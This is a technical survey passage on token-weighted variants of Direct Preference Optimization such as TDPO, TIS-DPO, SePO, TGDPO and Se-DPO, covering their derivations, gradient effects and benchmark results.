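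The random mask is also a weak control. Saini and colleagues needed about 21,000 random types to match the number of tokens that the frequent types cover. Masking 50 random types removes almost nothing from the loss, so that run is nearly the same as plain DPO.

### One pair under four selection rules

These methods would treat the earlier pair "The total is 12." and "The total is 13." differently. Cutting each response to its first 40% leaves "The total" in both, so the pair has no gradient. ConfPO keeps the number if the model gave it a lower probability than the average token in the sentence. D2PO gives all the tokens in such a short response nearly equal weights.

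ADPO could mask the number. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into digits, and Saini and colleagues' list of frequent token types for its tokenizer includes the digits 0 to 5, the space before a number, and the full stop. Masking all of these would leave only the terms from the shared opening, which cancel, so a pair that differs only in the answer would contribute no gradient.

Yet each of these rules matched or beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in at least one setting. A good score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the tokens that decided the preference. Whether a method has found those tokens is easier to check when a scoring rule defines them, as in the structured outputs that Fodeh and colleagues studied.

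## What a token weight does to the DPO objective

D2PO, ADPO and the DPO version of ConfPO all multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight. The weight makes that token count for more or less, as intended, but it also changes the gradient on every other token in the pair and the reward that the policy's probabilities imply.

### The weighted loss and its gradient

Let $a_t$ be the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ and $w_t$ its weight. The general weighted loss for one pair is

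$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\,a_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\,a_t\Big]$$

Plain DPO sets every weight to 1, and token selection allows only 0 and 1. If the weights are fixed numbers, differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

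The coefficient on a token is now $\beta\,w_t\,\sigma(-m)$. The weight $w_t$ scales this coefficient directly and also affects the margin $m$, which sets the factor $\sigma(-m)$ shared by all tokens in the pair.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the chosen and rejected responses have two tokens each. Partway through training, both chosen tokens have log-ratios of +1. The rejected tokens are "long", with a log-ratio of −1, and the wrong number "52". The table shows the effect of raising the weight of "52" from 1 to 3 while the other weights stay at 1.

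| Log-ratio of "52" | Weight of "52" | Margin | Pair factor | Coefficient on "52" | Coefficient on each other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| +1 | 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so the weights do not affect the margin, and tripling a token's weight just triples the push on that token. If training has already made "52" less likely, tripling its weight increases the push on it by only 19% and cuts the push on the other tokens by 60%. If training has made "52" more likely, tripling its weight increases the push on it more than fivefold and nearly doubles the push on the others.

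A positive weight can change how strongly the DPO loss pushes a token's probability up or down, but not the direction of the push. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a weight below 1 to tokens in the rejected response that seem good, and say that training will gradually make those tokens more likely. But the loss still pushes them down, though less strongly, so they could become more likely only through the updates to other tokens.

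Unequal weights also undo some of the cancellation between the two responses. If a word in a shared opening has different weights in the two responses, its gradients no longer cancel. At the first diverging token, with weights $w_c$ and $w_r$ for the chosen and rejected candidates, the gradient at the logits is proportional to

$$w_c(e_c - p) - w_r(e_r - p) = w_c\,e_c - w_r\,e_r + (w_r - w_c)\,p$$

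In plain DPO, the last term is zero, so the gradient does not push on the logits of other tokens. Suppose instead that the chosen candidate has weight 1 and probability 0.6, the rejected candidate has weight 3 and probability 0.3, and a third token has probability 0.1. The pushes on their logits are then +2.2, −2.4 and +0.2. Weighting the rejected candidate more than the chosen one therefore raises the logits of unrelated tokens in proportion to their probability, as in the squeezing effect.

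### The weight as a token-specific KL strength

Suppose that the KL penalty in the RLHF objective had a strength of $\beta_t$ at position $t$ instead of the same $\beta$ everywhere. Treating each position as a separate choice, the policy would maximize the average of $r_t - \beta_t \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_t/\beta_t}$, and solving for the reward gives

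$$r_t = \beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta_t \log Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities at that position add up to 1. In the weighted loss, the number in front of the log-ratio is $\beta w_t$, so $\beta_t = \beta w_t$. A larger weight corresponds to a stronger penalty. If one token's reward is 0.2 higher than another's and $\beta$ is 0.1, their log-ratios should differ by 2 at a weight of 1, but by only 1 at a weight of 2.

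Papers disagree about whether heavily weighted tokens must stay closer to the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that they must. They admit this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that important tokens dominate the implicit reward and are therefore most exposed to reward hacking. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same product of weight and $\beta$ in *TIS-DPO* by reweighting the data to imitate an ideal dataset.

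*Se-DPO* gives the opposite rule, $\beta_t = \beta / w_t$, so that important tokens may move further from the reference model. But its token reward multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta_t$, so this rule would put $1/w_t$ in the loss, whereas the method uses $w_t$. The derivation supports $\beta_t = \beta w_t$.

The intuition behind *Se-DPO* may still hold in training, because a preference pair constrains only the weighted total of the log-ratios. Suppose two tokens have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and their weighted log-ratios must add up to 2. If both log-ratios respond equally and independently to their gradients, gradient descent takes them to 1.2 and 0.4, so the heavily weighted token moves three times as far. If the data instead assigned half of the total to each token, the log-ratios would be 0.67 and 2. The KL reading describes a policy fitted to data that determine every token's reward,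 and real preference datasets don't contain enough information to do that.

There is some evidence that a single $\beta$ controls individual tokens poorly. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that, as the KL constraint weakened, DPO-trained models gave a small subset of tokens very different probabilities than the reference model did. A constraint on whole responses did not prevent these differences.

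### When the normalizing terms cancel

In plain DPO, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. In the token-level derivation, the value terms telescope, leaving only the value at the prompt, which cancels for the same reason.

This still works with unequal weights if each weight depends only on the text before the token. The appendix of *2D-DPO* lets $\beta$ vary by position, and the central identity becomes

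$$\beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Adding this up over a response again leaves only $V^*(s_0)$, so a weighted loss of this kind is exact. But most methods are meant to treat "42" and "52" differently in the same context, so their weights depend on the token itself. The maximization then leaves an extra term of $\beta(w_t - \bar w_t)$ at each position, where $\bar w_t$ is the average weight of the tokens the best policy might choose there. The weights in *2D-DPO* are scores for whole sentences, so they also depend on words that come after the token.

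Other derivations treat each position as a separate problem with its own $Z_t$, and these terms do not telescope. They are equal while the two responses share the same text, but generally differ once the responses diverge. In the earlier example, AA earns a reward of 2, every other response earns 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. If each token's score is the expected reward when the reference model writes the rest, a first A scores 1 and a first B scores 0. The logarithm of $Z_t$ is 0.620 at the prompt, 1.434 after A and 0 after B. When AA is compared with BB, the terms at the prompt cancel, but the 1.434 remains.

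Many weighted losses drop such terms. Zhu and colleagues justify this with a theorem. The leftover terms do not depend on the policy being trained, and the sigmoid is always increasing, so removing them does not change which policy maximizes the preference probability. This is true for one pair, but training averages the loss over many, and dropping the terms changes the relative influence of different pairs and hence the policy that training finds. For example, with a weighted margin of 1 and a leftover of 2, the pair factor is 0.047. Without the leftover it is 0.269, nearly six times as large.

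Other papers present their losses as approximations. *Se-DPO* notes that the terms generally do not cancel. Huang and colleagues replace the log-probability of a response with a weighted sum that no longer corresponds to a proper probability distribution, and they call the resulting policy near-optimal.

### TDPO adds a KL term and leaves the weights equal

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, dealt with the normalizing terms early on. In their method, TDPO, the policy at each position maximizes the reference model's advantage minus a KL penalty. The advantage is how much better a token is than the reference model's average choice, assuming that the reference model writes the rest of the response. Subtracting that average removes $Z$ and leaves a KL divergence in its place:

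$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

As with other forms of reward shaping, two complete responses differ by the same amount in total advantage as in total reward. If $D(y)$ is the sum of the KL divergences at every position of a response (the sequential KL divergence), the first version of the loss, TDPO₁, is

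$$L = -\log \sigma(m - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta D(y_l) - \beta D(y_w)$$

In the AA example, the target policy has an ordinary margin of 1.566 between AA and BB. The sequential KL divergence is 0.554 for AA and 0.120 for BB. Adding the difference, 0.434, to the margin gives the true reward difference of 2.

The margin $m$ in this loss is the same as in DPO, so TDPO gives every log-ratio a weight of 1. TDPO is called "token-level" because its loss is derived at the token level and includes a divergence at each position. Liu and colleagues point out that TDPO does not account for differences in token importance. Their loss adds weights to both TDPO's log-ratios and its KL terms.

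TDPO also has a different optimal policy from DPO. In the example, DPO's optimal policy gives a first A a probability of 0.807, while TDPO's gives it 0.731. The value of a first A in DPO depends on what the improved policy would write next, while in TDPO it depends on what the reference model would write next.

As a side effect, TDPO₁ lowers the loss when the policy moves away from the reference model on the chosen response. Zeng and colleagues therefore made a second version, TDPO₂, which treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when computing the gradient and multiplies $\delta$ by a parameter $\alpha$, usually 0.5. Gradients still flow through $D(y_l)$, so the added term mainly restrains changes on rejected responses, where Zeng and colleagues had found that divergence grows fastest under DPO. These changes turn the term from an exact correction into a practical penalty.

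Pythia 2.8B was trained on HH-RLHF and evaluated on its accuracy relative to the chosen responses and on the entropy of 25 sampled responses, where higher entropy means more variety.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

The gains did not carry over reliably to later models. In *2D-DPO*'s experiments, the TDPO₂ baseline scored 25.9 on Arena-Hard with Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 23.4 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 29.4 and 25.9 for DPO. TDPO's sequential KL term has stayed in use longer than the complete method. For example, *CHiP* (2025), which trains models on images and text, uses the term as the token-level part of a larger loss.

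### TokenRatio compares tokens at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, make a larger change. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, assumes a separate preference at each position. If an annotator prefers one response, TBPO assumes a preference for its token at position $t$ over the other response's token at position $t$, each in its own context:

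$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_{w,t}) - S(s_t^l, y_{l,t})\big)$$

The score $S$ is the reference model's Q-function in one version, TBPO-Q, and its advantage in the other, TBPO-A. The Q-function version gives each position its own margin:

$$m_t = \beta\big[a_{w,t} - a_{l,t} + \log Z(s_t^w) - \log Z(s_t^l)\big]$$

TBPO estimates the normalizing terms instead of dropping them. TBPO-Q trains a small network to predict $\log Z$ from the policy's hidden state, without passing gradients back to the policy. TBPO-A uses KL divergences in place of $\log Z$, as TDPO does, and estimates them from token probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues call this correction a weight, but it is added to the margin and does not multiply a log-ratio.

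The loss compares the odds in the data with the odds the model implies, $R_t = e^{-m_t}$. It uses a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function $h$ and its tangent. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[h'(R_t)R_t - h(R_t) - h'(1/R_t)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. In the experiments, $h(R)$ is effectively $\tfrac{1}{4}R\log R$, and the term for each position simplifies to $(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1)/4$. Its slope is $-(1 + e^{-m_t})/4$. At a margin of 0, the slope is −0.5, as in DPO. At a margin of 4, it is −0.255, while DPO's is −0.018. Each position therefore has its own factor in place of a shared pair factor, and that factor never falls below 0.25, so training keeps pushing on tokens that already have large margins.

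Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback. The table gives average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and training times on the same hardware.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1 h 52 min |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 2 h 29 min |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 2 h 38 min |

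Without the correction for different contexts, TBPO scored 68.37 on Llama 3 8B. The correction therefore accounts for about half of the gain over DPO. The other half could come from comparing tokens at each position, from the persistent slope, or from averaging over positions instead of summing over them as DPO does, but the ablation does not separate these possible causes.

The assumption behind TBPO is also hard to defend for pairs with different wording. In the marathon pair, it compares "It" with "A", "is" with "marathon", "42" with "is" and "kilometres" with "52". It never compares the right number with the wrong one, and it leaves out the last two words of the rejected response. TBPO also multiplies preference probabilities across positions, so the probabilities of preferring each response may not add up to 1. With two positions at 0.9, they are 0.81 and 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues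 describe the method as a surrogate derived from whole-response preferences, which is fairer than calling it a model of what annotators think about each token.

### Whether gradients pass through the weights

If the weights depend on trainable parameters, the gradient of the margin gains a term $\beta\,a_t \nabla w_t$ for each chosen token and $-\beta\,a_t \nabla w_t$ for each rejected token. The optimizer can then lower the loss by changing the weights without improving the policy. Suppose a chosen response has two tokens with log-ratios of +1 and −1, the rejected response's log-ratios are all zero, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With equal weights, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 raises the margin to 1 and lowers the loss to 0.313, although no token's probability has changed.

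Most methods treat the token weights as constants, so no gradient flows through them. Liu and colleagues compute their weights before training, and Zhu and colleagues take theirs from a model already trained with DPO. ConfPO updates its token selection as the policy changes, but its weights are either 0 or 1, so their gradient is zero away from the selection threshold.

*SparsePO* (2024) instead learns weights for each token's reward and KL divergence during preference training. *Se-DPO* uses the preference loss to train a small network that produces its weights. The network's inputs are the size of a token's implicit reward, without its sign, and the reference model's uncertainty. If the two tokens in the example had the same uncertainty, the network would have to give them equal weights.

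Unconstrained learned weights would tend to shrink together on pairs the policy ranks wrongly, which it most needs to learn from, and grow together on pairs it already ranks correctly, because both changes lower the loss. At a margin of −2, the loss is 2.127, and setting all the weights to zero lowers it to 0.693. At a margin of +2, zero weights would raise the loss from 0.127 to 0.693, while doubling the weights would lower it to 0.018. *Se-DPO* warns that learned weights could collapse toward zero because this would trivially lower the loss, but that is true only of wrongly ranked pairs.

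To prevent this, *Se-DPO* divides the weights by their average in each response, so that they always average 1. Huang and colleagues do the same by making the weights sum to the length of the response. This stops the weights from all growing or shrinking together, but it would still allow the change from equal weights to 2 and 0 in the example, because those also average 1.

### A lower average weight resembles a smaller beta

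If every weight in the dataset is 0.2, the weighted loss with $\beta$ at 0.1 is exactly plain DPO with $\beta$ at 0.02. When weights vary, their average scales $\beta$ in much the same way, so a method that mostly gives weights below 1 also lowers the effective $\beta$. Part of D2PO's gain over DPO seems to have come from this lower $\beta$.

Changing $\beta$ alone can have a larger effect than using a new weighting method. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two settings of DPO and with TGDPO.

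| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 34.8 | 26.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 41.7 | 30.4 |
| TGDPO | 43.9 | 34.3 |

TGDPO scores 9.1 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, but lowering $\beta$ in plain DPO already gains 6.9 of those points. A fair test of token weights therefore needs a DPO baseline with a well-chosen $\beta$. As another precaution, *2D-DPO* rescales $\beta$ during training to offset the average weight.

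Token weights can change the size of the update even when they average 1. If 100 tokens have gradients of equal size and unrelated directions, their sum with every weight at 1 is about 10 times as long as a single gradient. Giving half of the tokens a weight of 2 and the rest 0 makes it about 14 times as long, and giving one token a weight of 100 and the rest 0 makes it 100 times as long. Methods that concentrate weight on a few tokens can therefore take larger steps at the same $\beta$ and learning rate, although optimizers such as Adam reduce this difference.

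## Weights from estimated token rewards

Some methods estimate a reward for each token, then give more weight to the tokens with large rewards or train only on those tokens. The estimate is usually a log-ratio between two language models, so it may credit the wrong tokens, as DPO's implicit rewards may. The methods differ mainly in the source of the log-ratio, which can be a pair of models with opposite preferences, a small helper model, an earlier DPO run, or the policy itself during training.

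### An ideal dataset with equal token rewards

Liu and colleagues, who presented TIS-DPO at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, argue that DPO would be right to treat tokens equally if every token in the chosen responses had the same expected reward, and likewise within the rejected responses. Real data aren't like this, so the researchers treat the real dataset as a distorted sample of an ideal one and correct the distortion with weights, a technique called importance sampling (the "IS" in the name).

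In the ideal data, the expected reward of the next token is the same number $R^*$ in every context. Among the distributions that meet this condition, the one closest to the real data $D$ in KL divergence is

$$D^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{D(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{w_t}, \qquad w_t = k\,e^{\mu r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward, $\mu$ takes whatever value brings the expected reward to $R^*$, and $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the RLHF objective with these weights puts $w_t$ in front of the token's log-ratio in the loss. The loss also keeps TDPO's KL terms, although removing them made little difference.

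### Testing the premise

The case for equal rewards rests on a theorem about noisy pairs, in which the average token reward of the chosen response, $S_w$, is no higher than that of the rejected one, $S_l$. If token rewards are independent and each can vary within a range of width $c$, then for responses of $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens

$$\Pr(\text{noisy pair}) \le e^{-2\Delta^2/v}, \qquad v = c^2\left(\frac{1}{n_w} + \frac{1}{n_l}\right)$$

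where $\Delta$ is the expected value of $S_w$ minus that of $S_l$.

The bound implies that noise is less likely when the difference in average reward is large and the token rewards vary little. With 100 tokens in each response and token rewards that span a range of 2, the bound falls from 0.78 for a difference of 0.1 to 0.11 for a difference of 0.3. Liu and colleagues interpret the bound correctly in their appendix, but in their main text they conclude that a larger difference means more noise.

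Even the correct reading gives no reason to prefer equal expected rewards, because noise comes from the unpredictability of each token's reward. For example, a response whose three tokens always receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0 has no noise, even though the rewards are unequal. If each token instead receives +1 or −1 at random, the expected rewards are equal but there is a lot of noise.

The ideal dataset may also not exist. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $R^*$ must lie between the lowest and highest rewards in the real data. If every response in a dataset begins with the same word, reweighting cannot change the expected reward at that position. $R^*$ would then have to equal that word's reward for both the chosen and the rejected responses, but the derivation needs a higher $R^*$ for the chosen ones.

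In practice, TIS-DPO sets $\mu$ to 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones in every context, which does not make $R^*$ constant. Suppose the next token in a chosen response has a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Setting $\mu$ to 1 lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.27. If the possible rewards are 1 and 2 instead, the expected reward falls from 1.5 to 1.27. The two contexts still have different expected rewards, and the "ideal" chosen data are worse than the real data. The premise is therefore better seen as a motivation for weights that grow exponentially with estimated reward, and whether such weights help has to be tested by experiment.

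### Two models with opposite preferences

To estimate a token's reward, TIS-DPO compares a model $\pi^+$ that leans toward good tokens with a model $\pi^-$ that leans toward bad ones:

$$w_t = e^{\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}(\rho_t,\; -0.5,\; 1.5)}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$. The clamp replaces values outside the two limits with the nearest limit, so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways:

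- **Prompts:** one model plays both parts, with an instruction to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** one copy trains on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses.
- **DPO:** one copy trains on the preference pairs as they are and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

The table shows the weights for three imaginary tokens.

| Probability under $\pi^+$ | Probability under $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected |
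|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 | 0.61 | 1.65 |

Because the clamp's limits are not symmetric, a good token in a chosen response can have a weight of up to 4.5, while a bad token in a rejected response can have a weight of at most 1.65. TIS-DPO therefore distinguishes between tokens and can also emphasize chosen responses much more strongly than rejected ones.

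In the main experiments, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were trained on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and then responded to harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled safe.

| Method | PKU, Llama | PKU, Mistral | HH, Llama | HH, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 81.2 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Best other baseline | 79.8 | 85.5 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
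| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuning | 89.6 | 93.6 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO | 96.7 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

TIS-DPO improved very substantially on plain DPO when DPO-trained models supplied the weights, and helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose. Extra computation does not explain the gains. TIS-DPO needs about three times as much training, but plain DPO reached only 79.8% in the first column after three epochs. TIS-DPO also tolerated bad labels fairly well. When Liu and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels, its score in that column fell by 3.5 points, while DPO's fell by 9.2.

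Some of the published scores are worth checking because they match in ways that could be coincidences or copying errors. The two base models have identical scores on HH-RLHF with both trained versions of the method. For Llama, the prompted version also matches TDPO in every column except the win rate.

The weights seem to track relevance to some extent. GPT-4 listed the words that made a response harmless, and when DPO-trained models were used to estimate the weights, those words ranked on average at the 88th percentile of the weights in the response. The average was the 78th percentile with fine-tuned models and the 69th with prompts, and the three methods ranked in the same order in the safety results. Widening the clamp's limits to −4 and 8, which allows a weight of almost 3,000, cut the safety score from 96.7% to 91.8%.

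Liu and colleagues also report that the chosen response's reward rose during TIS-DPO training on Reddit summaries but fell under DPO. However, they measured a weighted reward, which can rise even as the response becomes less likely, so the result doesn't show that TIS-DPO prevents likelihood displacement. For example, if one token with a weight of 3 has a log-ratio of +1 and two tokens with a weight of 1 each have log-ratios of −1, the weighted total is +1, but the unweighted total, which determines the change in the response's likelihood, is −1.

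Most of these tests concern safety, where a few words often distinguish a refusal from compliance. On the more general UltraFeedback data, the DPO-based version raised Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.6 to 7.3, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to DPO's in 69% of comparisons.

### A small model selects the tokens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use the estimates to discard most tokens. Their method, SePO, trains a small model with DPO, which they call the oracle, and scores each token in the dataset by the oracle's log-ratio. It keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. If $K_w$ and $K_l$ are these two sets, the loss for the policy is

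$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\gamma}{|K_w|}\sum_{t \in K_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{\gamma}{|K_l|}\sum_{t \in K_l} \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scale parameter. There is no reference model, and the loss averages over the selected tokens, so SimPO is a closer comparison than DPO. The oracle can be much smaller than the policy, but Yang and colleagues used oracles with the same tokenizer as the policy, to avoid matching tokens across vocabularies.

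They trained oracles with about one billion parameters on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs and used them to train five policies. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Before | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
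| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 8.4 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

SePO led on all five policies, by 0.8 to 2.5 points over SimPO. It also led on Arena-Hard each time, by similarly small amounts.

Token selection may not explain the gain over SimPO. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens used to train Llama-2-Chat 7B, the win rate rose from 8.4% at 10% of the tokens to 14.8% at 50%, then stayed around 14.7% as the share approached 90%. Training on nearly all the tokens beat SimPO by about as much as training on 30% did, so some other difference between the two methods, or between their settings, probably accounts for the gain. The results do support the weaker claim that half of the tokens are enough.

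The choice of tokens matters when the share is small. Pythia 6.9B reached about 14.8% with a 1.4-billion-parameter oracle but only about 5.7% with a 70-million-parameter one, although the loss and the number of selected tokens were the same. The lower result was barely better than before training. TinyLlama ended up worse than before training when its oracle had seen less than 40% of the preference data. No run used randomly selected tokens, so the differences could arise because a good oracle picks better tokens than chance would or because a bad one picks worse ones.

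SePO performed better than the other methods when the training data was poor. After training on HH-RLHF, whose responses are older and weaker, Llama-2-Chat 13B scored 13.6% on Arena-Hard with SePO and 10.6% with DPO, compared with 12.0% before training. SePO may simply have limited the damage from bad data by leaving out most of the tokens. SePO was less successful at math and coding, where it had the best MT-Bench score in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning from scattered tokens interrupts the logic of a solution.

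### Reusing an earlier DPO run

TGDPO, which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, keeps every token and adjusts its weight according to a DPO model trained beforehand on the same data. If $\hat r_t$ is that model's implicit token reward, the weights are

$$w_t = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r_t \;\text{ (chosen)}, \qquad w_t = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r_t \;\text{ (rejected)}$$

with a positive constant $\alpha$. Good tokens count for more in the chosen response and less in the rejected one. To derive the loss, they replace $\beta$ with $\beta w_t$ at each token and drop the leftover normalizing terms.

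The size of these weights depends heavily on the settings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from PairRM, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the earlier model's $\beta$ was 0.01. Even an extreme log-ratio of −10 then gives a token in the chosen response an implicit reward of −0.1 and a weight of 0.95. A weight of 1.5 would require a log-ratio of 100. With weights this close to 1, TGDPO should produce almost the same model as plain DPO at the same $\beta$ of 0.1, but it scored 9.1 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. The published formula and settings do not explain the difference, so either the code uses larger rewards or the runs differed in some other way.

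For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $\alpha$ was 2 and the earlier $\beta$ was 0.1, so the weights varied much more. In the chosen response, a log-ratio of −2.5 gives a weight of 0.5, and a log-ratio below −5 gives a negative weight, which would lower the probability of a chosen token. Zhu and colleagues require positive weights and say that a small enough $\alpha$ ensures them, but 2 may not be small enough. At the tuned settings, TGDPO's largest gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was with this model, from 29.6% to 35.8%.

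Zhu and colleagues present TGDPO as robust. Its AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 42.5% and 43.9% as $\alpha$ went from 0.5 to 2, and changed by only about a point when the token rewards came from a weaker DPO model. The scores would also be this stable if the token rewards had little effect. TGDPO differed more clearly from other methods when training continued until the loss stopped falling. Its win rate stayed at 43.9%, while DPO's dropped to 30.7%, the level of the untrained model, and SimPO's to 4.6%.

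Starting from a Llama-3-8B model with no previous preference training, TGDPO scored 26.9% with token rewards from a SimPO model and 12.8% with token rewards from a DPO model. SimPO alone scored 16.4%. However, $\beta$ was 0.01 with SimPO's rewards and 0.1 with DPO's, so the source of the rewards is not the only difference between the two TGDPO runs.

### Token rewards change during training

Token rewards from an earlier model stay fixed while the new policy trains. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) selects tokens by the current policy's log-ratios, without a separate oracle, and explores using stronger reference models to improve the scores. *Se-DPO* (August 2026) also takes its weights from the policy during training, on the grounds that a fixed ranking goes out of date.

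The evidence comes from a DPO run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples. At 15 checkpoints, the analysis ranked the tokens of 200 responses by the size of their implicit rewards. The top 20% early in training shared 56% of its tokens with the top 20% at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. When tokens were ranked by their learned weights, or credit, in a separate run of the complete method, the overlap was only 33.6%.

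The importance of tokens shifts less than these figures indicate. Every log-ratio starts at zero, so an early ranking reflects the first few updates and much noise. In the second run, the network that computes the weights was also learning, which would change the ranking even if the implicit rewards stayed the same.

### Reward size divided by noise

The rule for the weights comes from a short optimization. Suppose each implicit reward is the token's true reward $r_t$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variance of the weighted sum is then $\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2$. To make it as small as possible without shrinking the signal, hold $\sum_t w_t|r_t|$ fixed at a constant and introduce a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

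$$2\,w_t\,\sigma_t^2 - \lambda\,|r_t| = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

For example, if two tokens have rewards of 2 and 1 and noise variances of 4 and 1, their weights are 0.67 and 1.33 after scaling to average 1. The signal is then 1.41 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 1.34 times for equal weights. The token with the larger reward gets the smaller weight because its reward is only twice as large while its noise variance is four times as large.

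Using the absolute value is a weakness of this rule. The DPO margin adds rewards with their signs, and a chosen response can contain bad tokens. The rule gives a chosen token with a reward of −2 the same weight as one with +2, and the loss pushes up the probability of both. TGDPO would reduce the weight of the bad token.

The true rewards and the noise are unknown, so Se-DPO substitutes the size of the policy's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction. Dividing the reward by the entropy can give a misleadingly large ratio when the entropy is close to zero. A negligible reward of 0.01 with an entropy of 0.001 would give a ratio of 10, while a reward of 1 with an entropy of 2 would give 0.5. Se-DPO therefore uses its small trainable calibration network, which has one layer of 16 units and 65 parameters, to convert the two quantities into a weight. Training took about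 7% longer than with DPO.

### Whether the weights reinforce early mistakes

If a policy's own log-ratios set its token weights, training could amplify early differences between tokens, because a token whose log-ratio grows early gets a larger weight and then grows faster. Suppose two tokens in the chosen response respond equally to the same push, but chance updates have left them with log-ratios of 0.2 and 0.1. Plain DPO pushes them equally, so when their total reaches 3.3, they stand at 1.7 and 1.6, still 0.1 apart. If the weights are proportional to the log-ratios, the tokens keep their ratio of two to one and reach 2.2 and 1.1, so the chance gap grows from 0.1 to 1.1.

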